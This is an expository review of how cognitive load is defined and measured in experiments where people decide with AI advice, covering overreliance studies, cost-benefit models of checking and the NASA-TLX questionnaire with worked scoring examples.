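# Measuring cognitive load in AI-assisted decision tasks, and why studies rarely do it

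## What cognitive load is and how AI-assisted decisions are studied

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory, the limited memory that holds information while a person thinks with it. In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system gives a prediction, perhaps with a confidence score or an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. People already use such systems when making decisions about medical diagnoses, credit and court cases. The AI's output can reduce how much the person has to think, but reading, checking and weighing it also take thought.

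Suppose a participant in an experiment plays a loan officer who has to approve or reject a loan. The screen shows an application for $12,000 from a 34-year-old with an income of $41,000 and $600 in a current account. Below the application, an AI system predicts with 72 percent confidence that the applicant will not repay, and a bar chart shows the account balance with the longest bar.

Without the AI, the participant would read the application and form a view. With it, the participant also has to read the AI's output and interpret parts of it, such as what the 72 percent refers to and what a long bar means. The participant then has to keep a first impression in mind and compare it with the prediction. If the two agree, the participant may stop there. A participant who was leaning towards approval has to judge whether the AI is right about this applicant, for example whether $600 is really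 a bad sign for someone with a steady salary. Even if the confidence score is accurate, about 28 in 100 such predictions will be wrong, and the screen doesn't show which ones. Finally, the participant has to settle the disagreement by accepting the prediction, overruling it or rereading the application.

Participants don't have to do all this, since they can copy the AI's answer or ignore it. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest that people may disregard predictions when the expected gain does not justify the time and mental effort. The same presumably applies to people who accept predictions without checking them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports something similar from an eye-tracking study of a tool for planning nurses' shifts. When the AI's advice came with an explanation, people looked more at the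 explanation and less at the shift plan, but their acceptance of the advice did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that the explanation had replaced independent checking. That is plausible, though eye tracking records where people look and doesn't measure how hard they think.

### Working memory and the three kinds of load

Cognitive load theory comes from research on teaching. John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, gave the first full description of it in 1988. The theory starts from the premise that working memory can hold only a little new information, and only briefly (restated in Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019, *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*). Those limits nearly disappear for material that a person has already organised in long-term memory. A fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one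 item, while someone still learning the alphabet has to hold many separate marks in mind.

Cognitive load theory measures a task's complexity by element interactivity, the number of pieces of information that a person must process together because they make sense only together. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, count 15 interacting symbols for a beginner who solves 3x = 9 by dividing both sides by 3 to get x = 3. A person who knows algebra processes the same symbols as far fewer elements.

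Intrinsic load comes from the problem itself. On the loan screen, the income means little until the participant compares it with the size of the loan, and a $600 balance means something different for a salaried clerk than for a farmer who is paid once a year. An experienced loan officer recognises the combination from earlier cases, so the same application puts less intrinsic load on the officer than on a student with no lending experience. Intrinsic load changes only when the problem or the person's knowledge changes.

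Extraneous load comes from how a designer presents the information. If the designer moves the bar chart to a second tab and labels the bars with database codes, the participant has to remember numbers while switching tabs and guess what the codes mean. That leaves less working memory for judging the loan, even though the loan itself is no harder to judge.

Germane load is the capacity that the participant spends on understanding, such as working out why a low balance might predict default or noticing that the AI tends to go wrong about people with irregular incomes. In 1998 Sweller and his co-authors treated it as a third quantity that added to the total and rose by as much as extraneous load fell. Total load should therefore have stayed the same when a teacher removed a source of extraneous load, but numerous experiments found that it fell. Sweller and colleagues now count only intrinsic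 and extraneous load towards the total, and use "germane" for the capacity spent on the problem rather than on its presentation.

Research on AI has not settled on the newer version. *AI as Extraherics* (Yatani, Sramek and Yang, 2024) proposes AI systems that ask questions and offer other perspectives instead of giving answers. It still lists germane load as a separate type and recommends that designers increase it, because it helps people build lasting thinking skills. Under either version, a low load score on the loan screen could mean that the layout is clear or that the participant has stopped thinking about the loan.

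Cognitive load theory needs care when applied to loan decisions instead of teaching. A teacher decides what students must learn, which determines what load is intrinsic. When a loan decision involves AI advice, the task can reasonably be defined in two ways. If the task is to judge the applicant, the confidence score and bar chart are part of the presentation, and any difficulty in reading them is extraneous load. If the task is to judge both the applicant and the AI's advice, comparing the two is part of the task, and the load is intrinsic. A researcher who reports that an explanation "raised extraneous load" has assumed one of these definitions and should state which.

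### Difficulty, load, effort and workload

Studies often use task difficulty, cognitive load, mental effort and mental workload as though they were interchangeable. They come apart quite easily.

A task can be difficult, meaning hard to do well, without putting much load on working memory. Chen and colleagues give the example of memorising the symbols of the chemical elements. There are many symbols, but a student can learn each one on its own, so the load at any moment is small. Loan decisions can be difficult for a different reason. Whether an applicant repays may depend on a redundancy or an illness next year, which no form records, so participants will often get such a case wrong however little there is to read. Difficulty is also partly a matter of perception. In *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) separate perceived difficulty, which depends on the person,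 from complexity, which is a property of the task.

Mental effort is the capacity a person actually devotes to a task. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994), in *Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks*, distinguish it from the task's demand with two mazes, A and B, of which A is more complex and so more demanding. Most people will put more effort into A, but some may give it little effort and try very hard on B. Others may work so hard on A that they do as well there as on B, so their performance doesn't show the extra demand. Paas and Van Merriënboer treated a maze's demand as the same for everyone, but in later work on element interactivity it depends on what the person already knows.

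Fred Paas and other colleagues later defined mental effort as "the cognitive capacity that is actually allocated" to the demands of a task (quoted in *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement*). They added that effort can therefore represent the actual cognitive load. This is a fair assumption about students who want to pass a course, but it is much less reliable for people given AI advice, because they can accept the advice without working through the task. A participant who copies the AI's answer on a complicated application has faced a high load but made almost no effort.

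Mental workload is an older and broader idea from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, the chapter that introduced a well-known workload questionnaire, define it as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. That burden includes time pressure and frustration as well as thinking. Workload can be high even when there is little to think about. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, points out that keeping watch can seem undemanding but carry an extremely high workload because it is so boring. Reviewing a long run of easy loan applications may carry a high workload for the same reason.

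Longo and colleagues reviewed 68 published definitions of mental workload and concluded that none is universally accepted. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains that the international standard ISO 10075-1 uses different terms. The standard defines "mental stress" as all the outside influences that affect a person mentally and "mental strain" as their immediate effect on that person. A report of high mental stress in a paper that follows the standard therefore does not necessarily mean that anybody felt stressed.

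Confusion over terms also affects the data. Sweller and colleagues note that researchers who use a common rating scale for mental effort have often replaced the words "invested mental effort" with "task difficulty". The participant who copied the AI's answer could truthfully rate the same application as very difficult and the effort as very low. Hart and Staveland found a similar problem when people rate their "workload" with a single number. One person may be rating the difficulty of the task and another the effort they made, and researchers can't tell which from the number.

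### The standard experiment

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions follow a similar plan. Researchers collect past cases with known answers, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and each participant decides a series of them. Some participants work without AI, others see the AI's advice, and others see the advice with an explanation. If researchers assign participants to these groups at random, they can attribute differences between the groups to what the participants saw.

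*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews 105 articles from 2013 to mid-2023 and counts 108 decision settings in them. Of these settings, 26 were in healthcare and 15 in finance and business. In 60 of the 108, the participants were not experts. In 39 of the articles the AI was simulated, which lets researchers choose how often it errs and on which cases. Steyvers and Kumar object that the judgments of real systems correlate to some degree with those of people, and that a simulation with preset accuracy leaves this out.

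The explanation itself usually takes one of a few forms:

- Feature weights show how much each piece of information counted towards the prediction, like the bar chart on the loan screen.
- Similar cases are earlier applicants whom the model treats as resembling this one, often with their outcomes.
- Rules state a condition, for instance that the model predicts default for balances under $1,000 combined with loans above a quarter of income.
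- Counterfactuals describe a change that would have reversed the prediction, such as a balance of $2,500 instead of $600.

A short explanation can still require a good deal of thought. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a counterfactual explanation that tells a refused loan applicant that a higher balance would have meant approval. The applicant will naturally infer that saving more is the way to get the loan. This can be wrong if the model is complex, because an even higher balance does not guarantee approval.

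*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) follows this pattern with house prices instead of loans. It compared no explanation, feature weights, counterfactuals that gave a single value, and counterfactuals that gave a range. Participants estimated the true price and the AI's prediction, then saw the right answers and any explanation. In another phase, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. Compared with no explanation, only the counterfactuals with a range improved participants' understanding of the model and their trust in it, as shown by their behaviour. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used a loan-approval game to compare types of explanation. Participants preferred short explanations they could act on, and their comments showed a tension between how informative an explanation was and how much load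 it imposed.

Comparing against a group that sees the AI's confidence score but no explanation is a stricter test of explanations. Steyvers and Kumar describe an experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues in which showing feature weights did not improve joint performance over showing confidence scores alone. The weights did make people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

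Researchers also choose when the advice appears. In the concurrent design, it is on the screen from the start. In the sequential design, the participant answers first, then sees the advice and may revise. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* found the concurrent design in 67 of the 131 interaction sequences it analysed and the sequential design in 28. The choice affects how well researchers can measure reliance, which means following the AI's advice. A participant in the concurrent design who rejects the loan, as the AI advised, might have rejected it anyway, so agreement is only a rough measure of reliance. In the sequential design, researchers can count how often participants who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer.

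Studies usually measure accuracy, reliance and the time each decision takes, but seldom cognitive load. If participants decide 20 loans and the AI is right about 15 of them, a participant who always follows it scores 75 percent. A second participant who follows it on 13 of the 15 correct predictions and 2 of the 5 wrong ones gets 13 + 3 = 16 loans right, or 80 percent, which is better than the AI alone. Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, so the rate is 5 out of 5 for the first participant and 2 out of 5 for the second.

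To reduce overreliance, some researchers add a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The interface may require the participant's own answer first, delay the advice or show it only on request. Results for accuracy are mixed. Among the studies that Steyvers and Kumar review, one found that a delay can improve decisions, while a direct comparison of the three procedures found no gain in overall accuracy. All three are meant to increase mental effort, so a higher effort score may be a sign that the procedure worked.

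People also differ in how willingly they make that effort. Need for cognition is a personality trait, measured by questionnaire, that describes how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. One participant may study the bar chart on the loan screen out of curiosity, while another skips it unless the procedure makes that difficult. Averaging their results can hide how the explanation affected each of them, which is one reason to measure the trait before participants see the first loan.

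## Deciding what a load measurement should test

An experimenter who adds a load measure to the loan study first has to decide what to test: whether the AI saves people effort, whether the screen overloads them, or whether they put effort into checking the advice. A low score is a good sign for saved effort and overload, but it can also mean that people did too little checking.

### Saved effort, overload and checking

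Researchers test whether an AI saves effort by comparing people who decide with it and people who decide without it. Steyvers and Kumar give the example of driver-assistance systems, which reduce the cognitive and physical load on drivers. If participants with AI judge loans as accurately as those without it and report less load, the AI has saved them effort. Researchers need to compare accuracy as well as load, because participants could also reduce their load by approving every loan.

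The saving may disappear when the AI is wrong. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes interviews with professional pilots, who worried that AI would fail in complex situations and become a burden when they were already busy. The pilots said they would not trust it blindly, but they also rejected reviewing every recommendation. A load score averaged over correct and incorrect advice could hide this problem.

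Steyvers and Kumar warn that too much information about a model can overload people and lead them to rely on it badly. To test for overload, researchers keep the AI and the cases the same and change the screen. Suppose a designer moves the bar chart from a second tab to the main loan screen. If load falls and accuracy doesn't, the new layout is probably better.

When participants are supposed to check the AI's output, a low load score may be a bad sign, because they may have stopped thinking. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a person's analysis when they mean to support it, which makes the person a passive supervisor. They suggest adding friction, such as questions that make people slow down and reflect. As with cognitive forcing functions, a higher load score may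 then mean that the friction worked. Holmberg and colleagues accept high automation where stakes are low or time is short. A low score is therefore a warning only when the person is expected to catch the AI's errors.

A researcher can ask several of these questions in one study, but should say in advance which result would count as success. Otherwise, they can call an explanation "clear" if load falls and "engaging" if load rises.

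### When checking is worth the effort

On the cost-benefit account of overreliance, a person checks advice when the expected gain from checking exceeds its cost in effort and time:

(p₁ − p₀) × B > C

Here p₀ is the chance of a correct final answer if the person accepts the advice unchecked, and p₁ is the chance if the person checks it. B is how much more a correct answer is worth to the person than a wrong one, and C is the burden of checking.

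Suppose checking a loan prediction raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.85, and each correct answer earns a bonus of 12 pence. The expected gain is 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 pence. If the check takes 30 seconds and the participant values time at £9 an hour, that time costs 7.5 pence. The participant loses 5.7 pence by checking, so accepting the advice unchecked is the better choice, even though it produces more wrong decisions. Checking would break even if the bonus were 50 pence or the check took about 7 seconds.

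The example leaves out several factors. The 7.5 pence covers only time, and many people also find hard thinking unpleasant. Many experiments pay a flat fee, so participants earn nothing extra for a correct answer and are rewarded for rushing. Some people check anyway, perhaps because they take pride in accuracy or enjoy the task. A real loan officer also has to consider the applicant and the bank's losses. Participants don't know the figures 0.70 and 0.85 either, and someone who believes the AI is nearly always right will see little to gain from checking.

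Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar condition for a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task alone. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong answer loses β, and solving the task costs λ in effort. A person who maximises expected reward accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. If γ and β add up to 12 pence and the effort costs 7.5 pence, the last term is 0.625. Someone who would be right 90 percent of the time should then accept advice that is right only 27.5 percent of the time. So people can overrely on an AI without overestimating it. They may know that they would do better alone and still find that the improvement isn't worth the work.

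Checking can also be partial. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a formal model from 2026, includes a separate cost for verification, which can rise more steeply the deeper the check goes. A quick look catches obvious errors, while recomputing the answer or asking an expert takes much more effort. A worker who finds an error then has to redo the task, and the 7.5 pence doesn't cover that work either. A participant may therefore have good reason to check the advice only briefly.

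### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the account with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations do not reduce overreliance, and the researchers suspected this was because reading the explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, an AI's list of ingredients is little help to someone guessing the calories in a photo of a meal if adding up the ingredients is as much work as guessing without the list.

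The five studies included 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. The standard pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, with no bonus.

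The first study had 340 participants and used grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. When participants saw only the suggestion, they overrelied more on medium mazes than on easy ones. As the researchers had predicted, the highlighted path reduced overreliance on the hard mazes and made no difference on the easy ones. They had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes, but the data did not clearly show one. They did not find the effect they expected from need for cognition on the hard mazes.

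Next, the researchers made the explanation harder to use. They gave 170 new participants the path as written directions ("left, up, right") and compared them with the 170 people who had seen highlights in the first study. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlights on both medium and hard mazes, and about the same as with no explanation. This fits the cost-benefit account, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the result.

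A third, exploratory study made the AI's errors more obvious. It added 31 participants to groups from the earlier studies, for a total of 286. For some of the new participants, the highlighted path stopped at the wall, and for others it crossed the wall and then turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version followed a wrong suggestion. That is too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that people will reject advice when they can see that it is wrong.

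The fourth study varied the benefit of checking by offering 114 participants one cent for each correct hard maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus. The highlighted path again reduced overreliance, and by more than the bonus did (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical models), though the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from separate models. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that the bonus stands in for other benefits, such as intrinsic satisfaction.

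The last study, with 76 participants, measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward after each of five choices to find the amount that made both options equally attractive. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for highlights on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) for highlights than for written directions.

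None of the five studies used a load scale. Participants rated how difficult the task was, and beyond that the researchers inferred effort from the size of the maze and the type of explanation. Such inferences can be wrong. The same team had earlier begun two studies with a reading task, whose hard version had five paragraphs instead of one, but stopped both early because the effects looked small. At least 17 of 57 participants in one of the hard groups described skimming, scanning or searching the text, so the longer version was probably not much more work. With a load measure, the team could have found this in a pilot study.

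Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because a path through a wall proves that the suggestion is wrong. The bar chart on the loan screen can describe the model accurately even when the prediction is wrong, so making it easier to read lowers C in the inequality but may barely change p₁. A later test, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, again found that full explanations reduced overreliance, but it used shortest-path and spelling tasks, where people can also check the answer themselves.

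### Later tests and objections

Later experiments support the idea that rewards affect reliance, but also show that a reward can easily produce the wrong behaviour. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

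| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for solving any image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus for solving low-confidence images | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance but hardly changed accuracy. Some participants admitted choosing "solve" to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. The group with the targeted bonus also reported more load on the NASA-TLX questionnaire than the group without a bonus, and completed fewer images. But on images where people tend to do better than the AI, this group's accuracy was 57.3 percent, against 49.9 percent without a bonus, so the extra load seems to have helped, at least on those images.

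In another experiment from 2026, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for participants without pay or feedback. The experiment did not test pay and feedback separately, and feedback shows people that the AI makes mistakes, so the improvement need not have come from the money.

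Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions about small visual details in films, which their AI nearly always got wrong. In a study of 843 people, some gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among participants with access to the AI, those with money at stake consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without money at stake. Their share of correct answers was 16 percent instead of 11, and they declined to answer 8 percent of the time instead of 2. But participants with the same stakes and no AI declined 41 percent of the time, so the money removed only a small part of the AI's effect on declining.

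A defender of the cost-benefit account can reply that these participants thought the AI was probably right and saw little reason to check. That may be true, but if researchers measure neither participants' beliefs about the AI nor the effort of checking, the account can explain almost any result. A defender can always say that people who followed the advice found checking too much effort and that those who rejected it found checking worthwhile. A proper test would ask participants how accurate they think the AI is, measure the effort of checking separately, and see whether the two predict who checks.

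Results on time pressure also fail to support the simple version of the account, in which a time limit makes checking harder and so increases overreliance. In another study, Shaw and Nave limited some of the 485 participants to 30 seconds per problem. Those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong advice 72.3 percent of the time under the limit and 74.6 percent without it. This isn't a clean test, because the limit also left less time to consult the assistant.

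Some people may want to check the AI's recommendation but be unable to. Zhang and Reicherts report two studies in which people could often rely on AI appropriately in easy decisions but overrelied much more in hard ones. They argue that a finished recommendation does little to help an uncertain person understand the decision. If so, p₁ in the inequality is barely higher than p₀, however hard the person tries. They also found that overreliance grew with repeated use, even when people had only short sessions spread over a longer period, so tiredness from long sessions can't explain the increase.

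Finally, the inequality treats each person as deciding alone. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who also respond to what others do. Making checking easier did not by itself curb overreliance, because the simulated people still copied others who used the AI unchecked. Letting them see others check did curb it. This is a simulation with simplified checking, so it shows only that the social effect is possible, but workplaces with shared habits are an obvious place to look for it.

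### Load and engagement

Even an accurate measure of effort doesn't show what the effort went into. Cognitive engagement is the active work of understanding the information in a decision, comparing alternatives and evaluating the evidence. A participant who spends a minute deciphering database codes on the loan screen has worked hard without considering whether the applicant will repay. An experienced officer may notice at once that the AI has misread a farmer's seasonal income, yet report almost no load.

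With compulsory checks, too, effort may not reflect engagement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that these checks can become a formality or make a person more attached to a mistaken first view. In the second case, the person may think hard, but mainly to defend the mistake.

In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger propose a separate questionnaire for engagement. They point out that most evaluations of decision-support systems look at the final decision, and that brain recordings and pupil measurements require equipment and expertise. They collected seven existing scales, mainly from education and healthcare, and rewrote some of the items. For example, a question about how often students use technology to compare sources became a statement that the system helped the person compare pieces of information.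 Other items cover exploring alternatives, understanding the recommendation and feeling confident about it.

Fischer and Schraffenberger have proposed items, but nobody has shown that they form a reliable scale or that high scorers catch more of the AI's errors. Many items ask whether the system helped the person to reflect, and a loan officer who always reflects carefully without its help could truthfully answer no.

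The confidence items are a bigger problem. Fischer and Schraffenberger include them because earlier research links confidence with critical thinking and less reliance on decision support. But in one of the film-question studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, the AI was usually wrong, yet average confidence was about 76 among people who could consult it and 30 among those who could not. People who copied its answers might therefore score well on these items.

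### Reading load alongside the decision

Until a tested engagement scale exists, researchers can compare load with whether the advice was correct and whether the participant followed it. This works best with a load score for each decision, because a single rating after 20 loan decisions covers both correct and incorrect advice. As the table shows, most combinations of the three have more than one plausible interpretation.

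| Load score | AI's advice | Participant's response | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Correct | Followed | The AI saved effort, or the participant copied it and was lucky |
| Low | Correct | Rejected | The participant ignored the AI and trusted a first impression |
| Low | Incorrect | Followed | The participant didn't check, or a simple explanation was misleading |
| Low | Incorrect | Rejected | The error was obvious, or the participant knew this kind of case well |
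| High | Correct | Followed | The participant checked and agreed, or got lost in the screen and gave in |
| High | Correct | Rejected | The explanation was confusing, or careful thought led to the wrong answer |
| High | Incorrect | Followed | The participant looked for an error and couldn't find it, or was overloaded and fell back on the AI |
| High | Incorrect | Rejected | Checking worked, or the participant solved the case without using the advice |

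## Measuring load with questionnaires

The simplest way to measure load in a loan decision is to ask the participant. Questionnaires need no equipment and work online, but they record only what people notice about their own effort and are willing to report. The best known is the NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland developed from ratings of ten workload-related factors in 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations.

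### Scoring the NASA-TLX

The participant does the task and then rates it on six scales. Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, scored from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Five scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, so participants who think they did well give a low score.

Next, the participant sees every possible pair of scales, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the participant picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5. Suppose someone in the loan experiment gives these answers after a block of loans:

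| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks they were | 30 | 2 | 60 |
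| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform at that level | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated, stressed or annoyed the person felt | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Sum | | 260 | 15 | 830 |

The weighted score is the sum of the products divided by 15, or 830 / 15 = 55.3. The raw TLX omits the pairwise comparisons and is the mean of the six ratings, 260 / 6 = 43.3. The weighted score is 12 points higher because this participant gave the most weight to mental demand and effort, which they also rated highest, and no weight to physical demand, which they rated lowest.

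The three weights of 2 are a little odd, because someone who ranked the six scales consistently would produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. This participant must have chosen in a circle, for example time pressure over performance, performance over frustration, and frustration over time pressure. The procedure allows this, and it hardly affects the result here, since any consistent ranking of those three scales would give a weighted score between 54.0 and 56.7.

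NASA's manual for the computer version of its Task Load Index tells researchers to collect one set of weights for each type of task, after the participant has some experience of it. Hart later described collecting the weights at the start of a study, as a record of what "workload" means to each person. The weights a person gives for a particular task could well differ from those they give for workload in general.

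The total score can change for reasons that have little to do with thinking. Suppose a new bar chart irritates the participant, and frustration rises from 50 to 80 while the other five ratings stay the same. The raw TLX rises from 43.3 to 48.3 and the weighted score from 55.3 to 59.3, although mental demand is still 70. Changes in separate ratings can also cancel out. If the AI cuts mental demand from 70 to 40 but raises frustration from 50 to 80, the raw TLX stays at 43.3, and a reader who sees only the total will miss both changes.

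Researchers should report all six TLX scales along with the total. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of a graphics interface, is a good example. It reports the raw TLX and the separate scales, labels the ends of the performance scale "perfect" and "failed", and leaves its added question about tired hands out of the score. But testing six scales gives six chances of a false positive, so researchers should say beforehand which scale matters most to their question.

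### Weighted or raw

The usability consultancy MeasuringU notes that many researchers skip the weights to save time. Hart found 29 studies that compared raw and weighted TLX scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart suggested that researchers could use either.

In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) critique how researchers in human-computer interaction use the questionnaire. They see little value in the weights, since a scale chosen in all five of its comparisons counts for only a third of the total, however important it was. They also cite Nygren (1991), who concluded that the weighted score varies less between people because it averages several ratings, and that the weights themselves add nothing.

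In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) defend the weights. They used the TLX to measure the load of completing three versions of the TLX. Participants answered a question about a chart and rated that task with one of the versions. The short version was the raw TLX, the medium version put all 15 pairs on one page, and the long version showed the pairs one at a time. Everyone then filled in a full TLX about the questionnaire they had just completed.

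The long version of the questionnaire took a median of 156 seconds and the short one 81. Participants rated the workload of the long version at 52.4 on average, compared with 43.1 for the short one. Frustration seems to explain more of this than time pressure, with a median of 70 against 40. The result is plausible, since choosing between "effort" and "mental demand" is tedious, but the study is closer to a pilot than a test. Only 20 people finished it, seven with the long version, ten with the short and three with the medium, and the researchers had recruited them by emailing visualization research groups.

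For the chart task, the seven people with the long version had an average weighted score of 65.3 and an average raw score of 51.8. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo take the gap as a sign that the raw TLX loses information about what mattered to each person. It also means readers can't compare a weighted score from one study with a raw score from another. In an experiment that compares versions of one loan screen, the raw TLX is probably good enough, and the 75 seconds saved are better used for a second measure of load.

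### Altered scales and digital versions

The reversed performance scale causes errors. NASA admitted in the manual that its order had confused some people, and Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, confirmed that it still contributes to confusion and wrong answers. If the participant in the example had read the scale the wrong way round and marked 70 instead of 30, the raw TLX would have been 50.0 instead of 43.3. Clearer labels should help, as should the full definitions, which Pahr and Di Bartolomeo recommend showing on screen whenever a scale appears.

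Babaei and colleagues examined a random sample of 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In 14 of them, the researchers had changed the number of points on the scales, most often to seven. NASA may be partly to blame, because one version it published described the scales as having seven points. Taylor found that the response format and the rounding of answers both affected the distribution of ratings, and that the format could affect which results were statistically significant. Rescaling seven-point answers to a 100-point range doesn't undo these effects.

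NASA offers its questionnaire as a paper form and an iOS app, but paper and screen may not give the same scores. Babaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Noyes and Bruneau as evidence that people report more workload on a computer, while Pahr and Di Bartolomeo cite the same experiment as showing that the two formats are comparable. All groups in a study should therefore use the same format.

Other researchers have changed what the scales measure. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, replaced frustration with emotional demand, and performance with the demand of monitoring one's performance. The new items fitted a single measure of workload better. The team also suggests removing physical demand, which would leave five items about mental workload. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index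 for Simulated Fighter Missions*, likewise suspect that some of the scales matter less when pilots train in a simulator.

Dropping physical demand makes sense when participants use a mouse to decide on loans, but it changes the score. In the example, the mean of the other five ratings is 50.0, almost 7 points above the raw TLX, although the participant's experience is the same. Hart accepts adapting the questionnaire if researchers test the new version before using it, but she objects to still calling it the NASA-TLX, because that makes it hard to tell when the original works.

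### The critique of the TLX and the case for keeping it

Babaei and colleagues doubt that the TLX measures anything well defined. The CHI papers in their sample used 22 different terms for what it measured, including workload, cognitive load and difficulty. Its developers chose the scales by searching for factors that correlated with workload in aviation and laboratory tasks, rather than deriving them from a theory of attention. Designers also learn little from the result, since they can't tell from a high frustration score which part of the screen to change.

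Another objection is to doing arithmetic on the ratings. A rating of 80 doesn't mean a third more workload than a rating of 60, and the step from 30 to 40 may not equal the step from 40 to 50. On such grounds, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) question whether the overall score means anything in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*. According to a checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the original 1986 report on the questionnaire included a test of validity but no figure for reliability and no test of whether the six scales form a single factor.

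Babaei and colleagues then ran an experiment with 98 people, who typed with a single key. A highlight moved across groups of letters, and participants pressed the space bar when it reached the right one. The highlight moved every second for half of the participants and every half second for the others. People with the faster version needed about twice as many steps per character (11.8 against 5.6), so the researchers expected them to report more workload. Their average raw TLX was 48, compared with 52 for the slower version, a difference that was not statistically significant.

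This is an awkward result for the TLX, but it has several possible explanations. Each participant tried only one speed, so nobody could compare the two. Of the 188 people who started, only 100 finished, and those who found the keyboard hardest may have been among those who left. Both versions also took about the same time per character, a little under six seconds, because one used twelve steps of half a second and the other used six steps of one second. Many participants may not have felt that the fast version was harder.

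The researchers also tried a newer questionnaire with 17 items about specific mental resources, such as short-term memory. It didn't detect the difference either, and its scores correlated only weakly with the TLX (0.23), so the experiment gives no reason to switch to it.

Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, provide evidence on the other side. To test whether AI agents could forecast people's ratings, they first collected ratings from 162 people. Each person did one kind of task in three versions: a standard one, one with more complex content, and one with worse presentation. On a shopping website, the more complex version made people verify their address and work around out-of-stock items, while the badly presented one hid product names until the cursor was over them. The average raw TLX score was 20.3 for the standard website, 26.4 with more complex content and 33.5 with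 worse presentation. Scores also rose significantly, by 3 to 11 points, in both altered versions of the other two tasks, which were drafting an email and solving a mystery with a chatbot.

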